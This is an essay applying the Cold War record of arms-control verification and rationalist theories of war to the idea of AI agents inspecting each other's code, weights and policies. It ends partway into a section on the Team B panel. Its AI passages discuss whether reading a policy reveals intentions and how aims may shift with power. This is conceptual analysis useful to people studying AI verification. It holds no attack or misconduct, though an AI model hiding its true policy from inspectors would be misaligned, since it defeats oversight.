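# Unverifiable intentions in Cold War arms control and mutual inspection of AI agents

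## Capabilities, intentions and why uncertainty about them causes wars

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that rival states hold. Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether each side is complying. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could verify much about each other's weapons, because missiles are physical objects that inspectors and satellite cameras can count. They could not verify plans to use those missiles in the same way, because the plans were partly in secret documents and partly in the minds of a few leaders, who would make some of the decisions only when a crisis forced them to.

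There may be more to inspect in an AI agent, which is a program that acts towards some end, such as negotiating a contract, with little human direction at each step. What determines its behaviour is stored in computer files, which other parties can copy, read and run. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) expected that AI systems would become better able to verify parts of one another's internal workings, and that this would change which promises are believable. In a later essay, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning systems about as broadly able as people, could copy themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until satisfied. Mutual inspection means that AI agents examine each other's code, weights or copies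 before acting. How much good it would do depends on what causes conflict, and political scientists have a fairly exact theory of what causes wars between states.

### Capability, intention, commitment

A capability is what a party can do, such as the number and quality of its weapons or the skills of an AI system. An intention is what the party would choose to do with its capabilities, now and in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Its choices in those future circumstances matter most, because a government with no plan to attack anyone this year might still attack if its neighbour's army were busy elsewhere. Scholars often use the word "intention" more loosely. *Understanding the Challenge of China’s Rise*, a review of English- and Chinese-language work, argues that a theory of intentions needs a definition that distinguishes them from motives, preferences, goals and grand strategy.

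To make a commitment is to bind one's own future actions in a way that others have reason to believe. A sincere intention to keep a treaty is not a commitment in this sense. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to remain so, because people change their minds and new leaders come to power.

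Inspecting an AI agent means examining its code, weights and policy. Code is the set of instructions that a computer carries out. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets in a neural network and that determine its behaviour. A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. In a simple program, the policy is written in the code. One line may make the agent accept any offer above 0.5 and refuse everything else, and a rival who reads that line knows the agent will refuse 0.4. In a neural network, the code mostly describes how to multiply and add the weights, and the policy lies in the weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly and test the copy on invented situations, but working out the policy by reading the weights is far harder, and nobody can yet do it completely. Because a policy covers situations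 the agent has never met, it is the nearest thing an AI system has to an intention in the sense above.

### Why there is almost always a bargain better than war

The standard theory comes from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and tries to explain why states fight when both sides would do better to settle beforehand. War is costly, so both would gain by agreeing in advance to whatever settlement the war would end in.

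Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also causes losses of a to A and b to B, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, then, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − a to war. B prefers any peaceful split that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means A's share must be smaller than p + b. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between p − a and p + b to war.

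With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, which equals the value that war would destroy. In Fearon's model, these costs measure the harm of war relative to how much a side cares about the prize, so a state that cares little has a high cost even if it expects light casualties. A low b means that B is willing to fight.

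The result assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough. The last assumption looks the weakest, since some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war but doubts that it often does, because states can add money or concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a bargaining range exists even when nobody can divide the prize. The sides could, for example, avoid the losses of fighting by drawing lots weighted by each one's chance of winning a war, but it would be difficult to get the loser to respect the draw.

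An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from reaching a deal that both preferred to fighting. It isn't enough to say that each side expected to gain from the war, or that no world government was there to prevent it. With p = 0.6, A expects to gain from fighting, but it still prefers a range of deals. Fearon finds two causes that meet this requirement: private information that the sides have reason to misrepresent, and an inability to commit.

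### Strong or weak

Private information is what one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If A puts its own chance of victory at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.4, with costs of 0.1 each, A will settle for no less than 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.5, so no settlement satisfies both. Fearon asks how two rational governments could disagree so badly, since they ought to reach the same estimate from the same evidence. The gap has to come from things that only one of them knows, such as the state of its army, its war plans, or an ally's promises.

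Now let A make a single demand, which B either accepts or answers with war. B is one of two types. If B is strong, A would win a war with probability 0.4; if B is weak, with probability 0.8. Costs are 0.1 each. B knows its own type and A does not. (The numbers are only illustrative, but Powell describes the same kind of case, in which one side's military strength is the hidden fact.)

A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.5. A weak B expects only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it accepts any demand up to 0.9. A therefore has two demands worth considering, 0.5 and 0.9. A demand between them, such as 0.7, would lead a strong B to fight, as 0.9 would, but would take less from a weak B.

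| A's demand | If B is strong | If B is weak | A's average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | War, worth 0.3 to A | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | 0.6 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being weak. The bold demand is worth 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.6q, which exceeds the 0.5 A can get safely whenever q is above one third. At even odds, A makes the bold demand, and half the time there is a war. War can therefore occur even when A makes no mistake and has no taste for violence, because the demand with the higher expected value still carries a risk of war.

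If A could verify B's type, it would ask a strong B for 0.5 and a weak B for 0.9. Both would accept, and there would be no war. If the two types are equally likely, A's average would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. B would gain nothing, because the strong type would still end with 0.5 and the weak type with 0.1. A gets all the savings from avoiding war because only A makes an offer, and a different bargaining procedure would share them. Still, the example shows that the party that has to open itself to inspection need not be the one that benefits.

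In Fearon's own proof, both sides agree about strength, but A doesn't know B's cost of fighting. Suppose A's chance of winning is p = 0.6, A's cost is 0.1, and B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.3. A determined B, with the lower cost, concedes up to 0.7, and a reluctant B concedes up to 0.9. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A risks it by demanding 0.9 if it thinks B is more likely than not to be reluctant. A is uncertain about B's intentions here, because it doesn't know whether B would fight rather than concede 0.9. This may well be more common than uncertainty about strength. Fearon observed that leaders in crises very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, but he knew of no clear case in which the other side's firmness led a leader to lower his estimate of his own chance of victory.

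### Why B cannot simply tell A

A cannot find out whether B is strong by asking, because a weak B gains by lying. If A believes B is strong, A demands 0.5 and B keeps 0.5; if A knows B is weak, B keeps only 0.1. A weak B therefore makes the same claim as a strong B, and A learns nothing from it. In his hidden-cost model, Fearon lets B announce anything without penalty before A makes its demand. He proves that, as long as A does not choose among demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

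Actions that involve sacrifice or risk show B's strength and determination more convincingly than words do. B might mobilise its troops, station forces abroad, or stake its leaders' reputation at home on standing firm. Such an action is informative only if a weaker or less determined B would hesitate to take it. The actions that best meet this condition also make war more likely, so a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it is willing to fight one.

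Much of this happened in the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would say such a thing whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want his country to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly it supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may for this reason not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

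His example of hidden strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. The Russians thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own little-tested army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but it could not use what it knew to get one. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about the quality of its troops. Even if they had been willing to believe Japan, a convincing explanation of how it planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

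### Wars that better information would not stop

The strong-or-weak example does not show that knowledge always brings peace. It ends peacefully once A knows B's type because, in the model, some concession is better than war for every type. Powell objects that this gives a strange reading of some real wars. Through the 1930s Britain was deeply unsure what Hitler wanted, and it made concessions partly in the hope of finding a point at which he would be satisfied. War came as that uncertainty shrank. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that they faced someone they were unwilling to satisfy. Powell grants that Germany may still have misjudged British resolve in 1939, but he finds it hard to attribute Germany's invasion plans in the summer of 1940 to such a misjudgment.

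He looks instead to the second of Fearon's causes, the inability to commit. Two gunslingers might each prefer peace to a duel, but like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Even if they understand each other perfectly, neither can make a believable promise without a sheriff. States face the same problem when striking first brings a large advantage. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, and each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of what is at stake, A will hold back only for a share above 0.65 and B only if A's share is below 0.55, so no split satisfies both. Both would still prefer some splits to fighting, since they cannot both strike first, but neither can trust the other to leave such a split alone. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large, and thinks it more commonly narrows the range of splits both sides would accept, which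 makes other causes of war more dangerous. An expected shift in power can also make a promise worthless.

Many people would instead blame the security dilemma. Jervis uses the term for the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. Jervis thought the dilemma eases when states are hard to conquer and when defending is easier than attacking, whereas Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and almost always compete as a result. Fearon accepts that the dilemma may contribute to arms races but denies that it explains war by itself. Even if one state's weapons alarm another, there should still be a bargain that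 both prefer to fighting, so something else must explain why they fail to reach it.

The security dilemma adds a second kind of lie. In the strong-or-weak example, B gains by looking tougher than it is. A state caught in the security dilemma wants to look friendlier than it may be, so that others don't arm against it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares the two situations and concludes that an honest state has more trouble being believed when it is trying to reassure. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while it is still weak, so good behaviour now reveals little about what a rising state will do later. Gestures that would show good faith also often leave even an honest state more exposed. The two situations can occur together, as when the United States and China bargain over Taiwan while Washington tries to work out what China wants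 from the wider international order. Anyone who has only a rival's statements to go on must then guess whether the rival is exaggerating its toughness or its friendliness.

Of these causes, hidden strength is the most promising target for inspection, at least where strength consists of objects that can be counted. Jervis thought that inspection could also ease the security dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, because inspection calms immediate fears and gives warning of new dangers. He added that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not develop aggressive intentions later. He was writing about states, whose later intentions do not yet exist when the inspectors visit. An AI agent's policy already contains its responses to situations that have not come up, so an inspector who could fully read the policy would also learn the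 agent's later choices, as long as nobody retrained or replaced the agent. It is much less clear that reading a policy would cure an inability to commit, since a gunslinger who could read another's mind and found a plan to shoot him in the back would still have reason to shoot first.

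## How the superpowers checked each other's weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union had two ways to check each other's weapons. National technical means, such as satellites, radar and seismometers, needed no help from the monitored side. On-site inspection used people or instruments that the monitored side admitted to its territory. Until the late 1980s the Soviet Union accepted no agreement that allowed inspectors onto its soil, so the treaties of that period dealt mostly with things each side could observe from outside.

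Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace this pattern to what they call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves a state is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the inspector can exploit. They find signs of this trade-off in virtually every negotiation between the superpowers.

### What each kind of monitoring could see

| Means | What it showed | What it missed |
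|---|---|---|
| Photographic satellites | Missile silos, submarines in port, large radars | The insides of buildings; launchers that moved at night |
| Seismometers | Large underground nuclear explosions | Whether a small tremor was an explosion or an earthquake |
| Antennas tuned to missile tests | The size and performance of a missile in flight | Anything the tester encrypted or recorded on board |
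| On-site inspection | Whatever inspectors could enter, open or scan | Places the host kept closed |

The phrase "national technical means" entered US-Soviet treaties in 1972 and soon became standard, but no treaty defined it, as Krass (1985) points out in *Technology and politics*. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately hide things from them. American officials did not want to list their more secret methods, and a partial list might have left the omitted ones without this legal protection. According to American negotiators, the Soviet Union also avoided a definition because it did not want to recognise American listening posts in third countries.

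The antennas that picked up radio signals from missile tests caused the most trouble. A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, back to its makers. American analysts could use these signals to estimate how heavy a load the missile carried, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited. The signals also helped them estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit but which mattered greatly to military planners. The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but did not clearly define when that was the case. Krass suggests that satellite photography won acceptance partly because it is difficult to interfere with, whereas radio signals are easy to encrypt. Even monitoring from outside a country therefore revealed more than whether it was complying, and the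 monitored side limited what could be learned where it could do so easily.

### The test-ban talks, 1958–1963

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Tests in the air leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, so a ban on them needed no inspectors. Underground tests were harder to police, because the seismometers of the time could not reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Western governments wanted the right to inspect the sites of unexplained tremors. Soviet negotiators replied that visits should be voluntary and that compulsory ones would be espionage.

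By the early 1960s both sides had accepted some inspections in principle but disagreed on how many to allow each year. The United States had started at about 20 and came down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet Union offered two or three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed American negotiators had hinted that three would be enough, but they denied it. Neither side compromised further. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

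Documents that Coe and Vaynman collect in an online appendix suggest that the Soviets had a serious reason not to split the small difference between three and seven inspections. According to a secret paper written for the American arms control agency in 1963, their main concern was military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal targets for a strike on Soviet forces. The leadership also disliked having people on its territory whom it did not control. In 1959 it had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, so it did not object to inspection as such.

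### Satellites, a failed freeze and SALT I

The Soviet Union at first objected to observation from above as firmly as it objected to inspectors. In 1955 it rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for mutual overflights, and in 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. It also condemned the first photographic satellites, but dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation. Krass thinks Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. From 1961 until 1978, American officials would not publicly admit that the United States was photographing Soviet territory from space, which probably made the practice easier for Soviet leaders to tolerate.

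Coe and Vaynman test their argument on two similar proposals from these years. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials worried that Soviet inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry its warheads back through the atmosphere, would learn too much about American designs. But they also concluded that without such access they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying.

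Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which limited similar forces and required no inspectors. By then satellites were good enough for Washington to rely on. They could count launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead.

This comparison is suggestive but imperfect. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so they were already in use before the first negotiation and only improved before the second. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge that the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse the freeze in 1964, because it would have been left behind in numbers. By 1972 it had largely caught up. The switch from limiting missiles to limiting launchers is better evidence, because it is hard to explain except by what satellites could photograph. The drawback was that SALT I put no limit on warheads, and both sides spent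 much of the 1970s fitting several to each missile.

### Two violations

The ABM Treaty, signed alongside the SALT I limits in 1972, restricted defences against ballistic missiles. It required large new radars built to give early warning of an attack to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because the same kind of radar deep inside a country could guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet land. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to take it down.

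The treaty's rule depended only on where the radar stood and which way it faced, and photographs could show both, even though they could not show what the radar was for. A building that size takes years to finish, so the Americans found it long before it could work.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had none of these features. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. From above, a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments were suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and many outside experts found this plausible for years. Outsiders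 grasped the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Despite the discovery, the American government opposed stronger monitoring under the convention in 1991. Its main reason, according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, was to protect America's own biodefence work.

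### When a treaty needs no inspectors

Arms races, like wars, are puzzling because both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to the eventual outcome. By one estimate, the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Fear of cheating could explain why the superpowers didn't reach such an agreement, but a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect its weapons. Coe and Vaynman built their model to explain why states so often refuse inspections.

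A is the state that monitors, and B is the state that might arm. They divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is less than 1. In each period A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Any such action ends the game in conflict. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, the game also ends in conflict. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms at a cost of k.

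The investment succeeds with probability λ, and everyone sees the new weapons if it does. If it fails, A still learns of the attempt with probability τc when B is closed to monitoring and τo when B is open, where τo is at least as high as τc. A never gets a false alarm.

Without a deal, B keeps trying to arm, and A either puts up with it or responds with conflict. Both outcomes waste resources. Let S be the value that the two would save by agreeing that B will not arm. A can use this saving to reward B with better offers, and withdraw the reward if it catches B cheating. Let G be how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

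δ[λ + (1 − λ)τc]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, which is the saving S multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the weapons appear or because A detects a failed attempt. The right side is B's expected gain minus the cost of trying. If detection is likely enough, B can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating.

Suppose δ = 0.9, so that a prize of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. Conflict is worth 4 to A and 5 to B, so it destroys 1. If B acquired the new weapons, its position would be worth 9. Each attempt to acquire them lowers B's payoff by 0.3 and succeeds one time in five. A would rather fight than watch B arm, so a deal avoids the loss of 1 from conflict, and G is 9 − 5 = 4.

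B's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.3 = 0.42. Its expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τc) = 0.18 + 0.72τc, where τc is the share of failed attempts that satellites would catch. The loss equals the gain when τc is one third. If satellites would catch half of failed attempts, the two can make a deal without inspectors. If satellites would catch only a fifth, the expected loss is about 0.32 and B would cheat.

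### When inspections make a deal unsafe

If satellites are too unlikely to detect arming, B can let inspectors in, which raises the chance of detection from τc to τo. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learn only whether B is arming, some deal is always possible without perfect detection, however great the temptation to cheat. If A would notice any arming at once, a deal leaves A at least as prepared as it would be without one, and both sides save the cost of an arms race.

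Inspectors usually learn other things as well. They may find out how an air base is laid out, how few shells are in the depot, or which officers are discontented. Such knowledge improves A's prospects in a conflict, and A might then prefer to attack or outbuild B rather than keep the agreement. Let W be the value of conflict to A while B is open. Let E be what B can expect if it expels the inspectors and starts arming. A deal with inspections has to meet the earlier condition, with τo in place of τc and with S and G recalculated for a B that A can punish while it is open. It must also satisfy

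δW + E ≤ δ/(1 − δ).

The right side is the total the two sides can share from the next period onward. If A's gain from exploiting the inspections plus B's gain from ending them exceeds this total, no way of dividing it keeps both sides in the agreement.

In the example, E is 0.9 × (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5) − 0.3 = 4.92, and the right side is 9. That leaves 4.08 for A, so W can be at most 4.08/0.9, or about 4.53. Conflict was worth 4 to A before the inspectors arrived, so the deal fails if their discoveries raise that value by more than about 0.53.

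If satellites alone catch a fifth of failed attempts, and whatever A gains in a conflict B loses, the outcome depends on how much information of military value inspectors gather as they get better at catching B.

| Value that moves from B to A for each extra 0.1 of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that keeps A in the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | No limit | A deal is possible |
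| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.73 | A deal is possible |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.38 | No deal is possible |

In the last case, any inspection strict enough to deter B from cheating also gives A a reason to turn on B. Like the two gunslingers, A cannot commit itself to restraint. It would gladly promise not to exploit what the inspectors learn, but B has no reason to believe the promise. B therefore keeps the inspectors out even if it would have honoured the treaty.

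The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and on what is near it. States make uranium and plutonium for bombs slowly, at a few large plants that inspectors can monitor. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to search the bases. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

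They find the same pattern between the world wars. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors because they limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in plain view. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a state could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use. Britain refused to allow inspections. Its Admiralty warned that they might reveal how far stocks of war material had run down, and ministers feared France would then lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it.

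### The INF Treaty and the gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both superpowers to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites could not count the missiles reliably. In the first round of negotiations, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet negotiators refused, arguing that inspectors would use the visits to study Soviet weapons in general.

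Washington then had second thoughts about its own proposal. American officials had sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that Moscow would refuse and the United States would look more open. As an agreement came closer, they had to consider allowing Soviet inspectors into American plants that held secrets about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics inside the government called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA argued against any on-site inspections. In 1988 the head of the American arms control agency told Congress that inspection anywhere at any time put national security at unnecessary risk.

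The replacement was narrower. Inspectors could check the declared missiles, watch their destruction, confirm that sites had closed, carry out some inspections at short notice, and permanently monitor the gate of one factory on each side. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would go on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked much alike and had the same first stage, so an inspector could not tell by looking at a closed canister which one was inside. Opening every canister would have answered the question, but it would also have shown the Americans far more of the SS-25 than the Soviets would accept.

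The second stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 differed in size, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the canister as a missile left the plant. The scan showed whether the missile was an SS-20 and revealed little else about an SS-25. Soviet officials still watched the device closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this system. They accepted that, which is the right choice under the model if enough cheating would still be detected.

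Coe and Vaynman treat the treaty as a case in which a trade-off that had looked severe came to look mild. The American evidence supports them well, because the same president was in office throughout and his government backed away from its own proposal once American factories were at stake.

Soviet behaviour is harder to interpret. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the political leaders around him concluded that the army was mostly hiding its own disorder from them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that inspectors of conventional forces would see "all that shame", and the politicians overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, when the United States was asking only to place them at the gates. Some of these offers were probably bluffs. Soviet forces had not become much safer to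 inspect in two years, so the main change was in how the leadership judged the risk. The theory allows for such a change, because its predictions depend on how governments perceive the trade-off, but it does not explain why a new leader perceived it differently.

Inspections continued under later treaties, the last of which was New START. Russia had suspended the treaty's inspections, according to RFE/RL, before the treaty expired in February 2026. Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START*, for the German broadcaster DW, that the expiry left American and Russian arsenals without limits for the first time in decades. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

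### Iraq, where a refusal looked like guilt

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq deceived the inspectors for years, and they learned of most of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it went on obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it had something to hide. After the American invasion of 2003, investigators found none of the banned weapons, although they concluded that Saddam had planned to resume work once sanctions ended.

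Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq was protecting Saddam himself. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places connected with his security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him, so inspectors could not investigate one activity without learning about the other. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

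Some American analysts suggested at the time that Iraq might be resisting for this reason, but senior officials took little notice. In 2002 the intelligence agencies again concluded, almost entirely by assumption, that Iraq was pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had hidden its programmes skilfully before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

The model leaves out this kind of mistake. In it, A knows how much B would lose by opening up, and everything else about B except whether it is secretly arming, so A would understand why an innocent B might refuse. American leaders did not know how dangerous the inspections were to Saddam, so they took his behaviour as proof of guilt, even though an innocent government in his position would also have had reason to behave that way. Coe and Vaynman also say that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would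 have been no war. That follows only if banned weapons were the main reason for the invasion, as they believe. A government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have invaded anyway.

### Other explanations for the rarity of arms control

Many scholars put more weight on domestic politics. American presidents needed the Senate to approve their treaties, and senators often debated whether the government could catch the Soviet Union cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves were disagreeing about how much monitoring was enough. If inspections had revealed only whether the Soviet Union was complying, a president could have asked for as many as the most suspicious senator wanted, and Moscow would have had no reason to refuse. This argument is persuasive about senators who doubted verification, but less so about opponents who wanted the weapons for their own sake or profited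 from making them.

Another possibility is that states use arms control to get ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims that governments bring to negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government that seeks advantage tries to limit its rival more strictly than itself, or to restrict the kinds of weapon in which the rival is stronger. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of major warships for every ten that each of them was allowed. If each side accepts only terms that favour it, the two will sign few treaties, however good the inspections are.

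Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government bent on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. A treaty could give each side the position it would have reached by racing and save both the cost of the race. This works in the model because both sides know how the race would turn out. Real governments often disagree about that, for the same reasons they disagree about who would win a war. In 1964 the United States was well ahead and proposed freezing the numbers where they stood. The Soviet Union expected to catch up, and inspecting existing missiles could not have shown which side was right about the next ten years.

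## Why inspectors could not check intentions

No treaty between the superpowers provided for inspecting intentions, although several proposals dealt almost entirely with them. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked for agreements in which each side would promise not to use force, or not to use nuclear weapons first. In *The politics of verification* (1985), Krass cites a Soviet military author who thought such promises would remove the need to monitor the other side's forces. American negotiators thought a promise was worth little unless they could check that the other side was keeping it.

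The disagreement went back to June 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and wanted it working before America gave up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bombs first and deciding later how to enforce the ban.

In 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pledged that his country would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Neither satellites nor inspectors could check this pledge, because it limited only a decision that Soviet leaders had yet to make. Even Soviet war plans would have been a poor guide to what those leaders intended, because general staffs write plans for wars that their governments hope to avoid.

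### Rosato's argument

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers cannot be confident that their rivals are peaceful. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, he considers the possible sources of such confidence and rejects each one.

Inspectors cannot learn a state's intentions directly because very few people know its plans for using force against a major rival. Even in a democracy those people want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if someone asks. Their statements don't help, since a state may have reason to exaggerate its friendliness or its toughness.

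Rosato argues that states cannot reliably infer a government's intentions from what kind of government it is. He says that historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even knowing a state's goal would not show whether it plans to attack, since a state that wants only security may try to get it by destroying its rivals. He also denies that democracies are more peaceful than other states.

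Governments were left to judge intentions from actions, and most actions fit several intentions. Great powers rarely make deep cuts in their forces, because the cuts might leave them vulnerable. Buying defensive weapons proves little when governments can't agree which weapons are defensive, as happened at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Joining an international institution is also weak evidence if a powerful member can ignore the rules.

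Each of these points shows that one kind of evidence is unreliable, but several weak clues can still add up to a strong case if a hostile state would find it hard to fake them all. Rosato's last point is harder to answer. Even a state that knew its rival's present intentions could not know what that rival would intend later.

### Peaceful now, or peaceful in ten years

A government can keep its current intentions secret, but a good enough spy could discover them. Even that spy may not be able to find out what the government will intend in ten years, because those intentions may not exist yet. Leaders may be replaced or change their minds, as Jervis pointed out, and a new weapon or alliance may make aggression look more attractive.

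Suppose inspectors could prove that a government is peaceful today, but it has a one in ten chance of turning hostile each year. The chance that it stays peaceful for seven years is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. Missiles often stay in service longer than that.

Patell and Guest (2026) call this problem "type shift" in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it would do with very powerful AI. They also describe a related problem, "power shift", in which a state's conduct while others can restrain it may reveal little about how it will act once they cannot. Gaining power can also change a government's aims, since it may discover ambitions it did not have when it was weaker.

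### Team B and the meaning of Soviet missiles

The superpowers had to guess each other's intentions, and American experts argued openly about how to do it. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts examine the secret evidence behind the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which studied Soviet aims.

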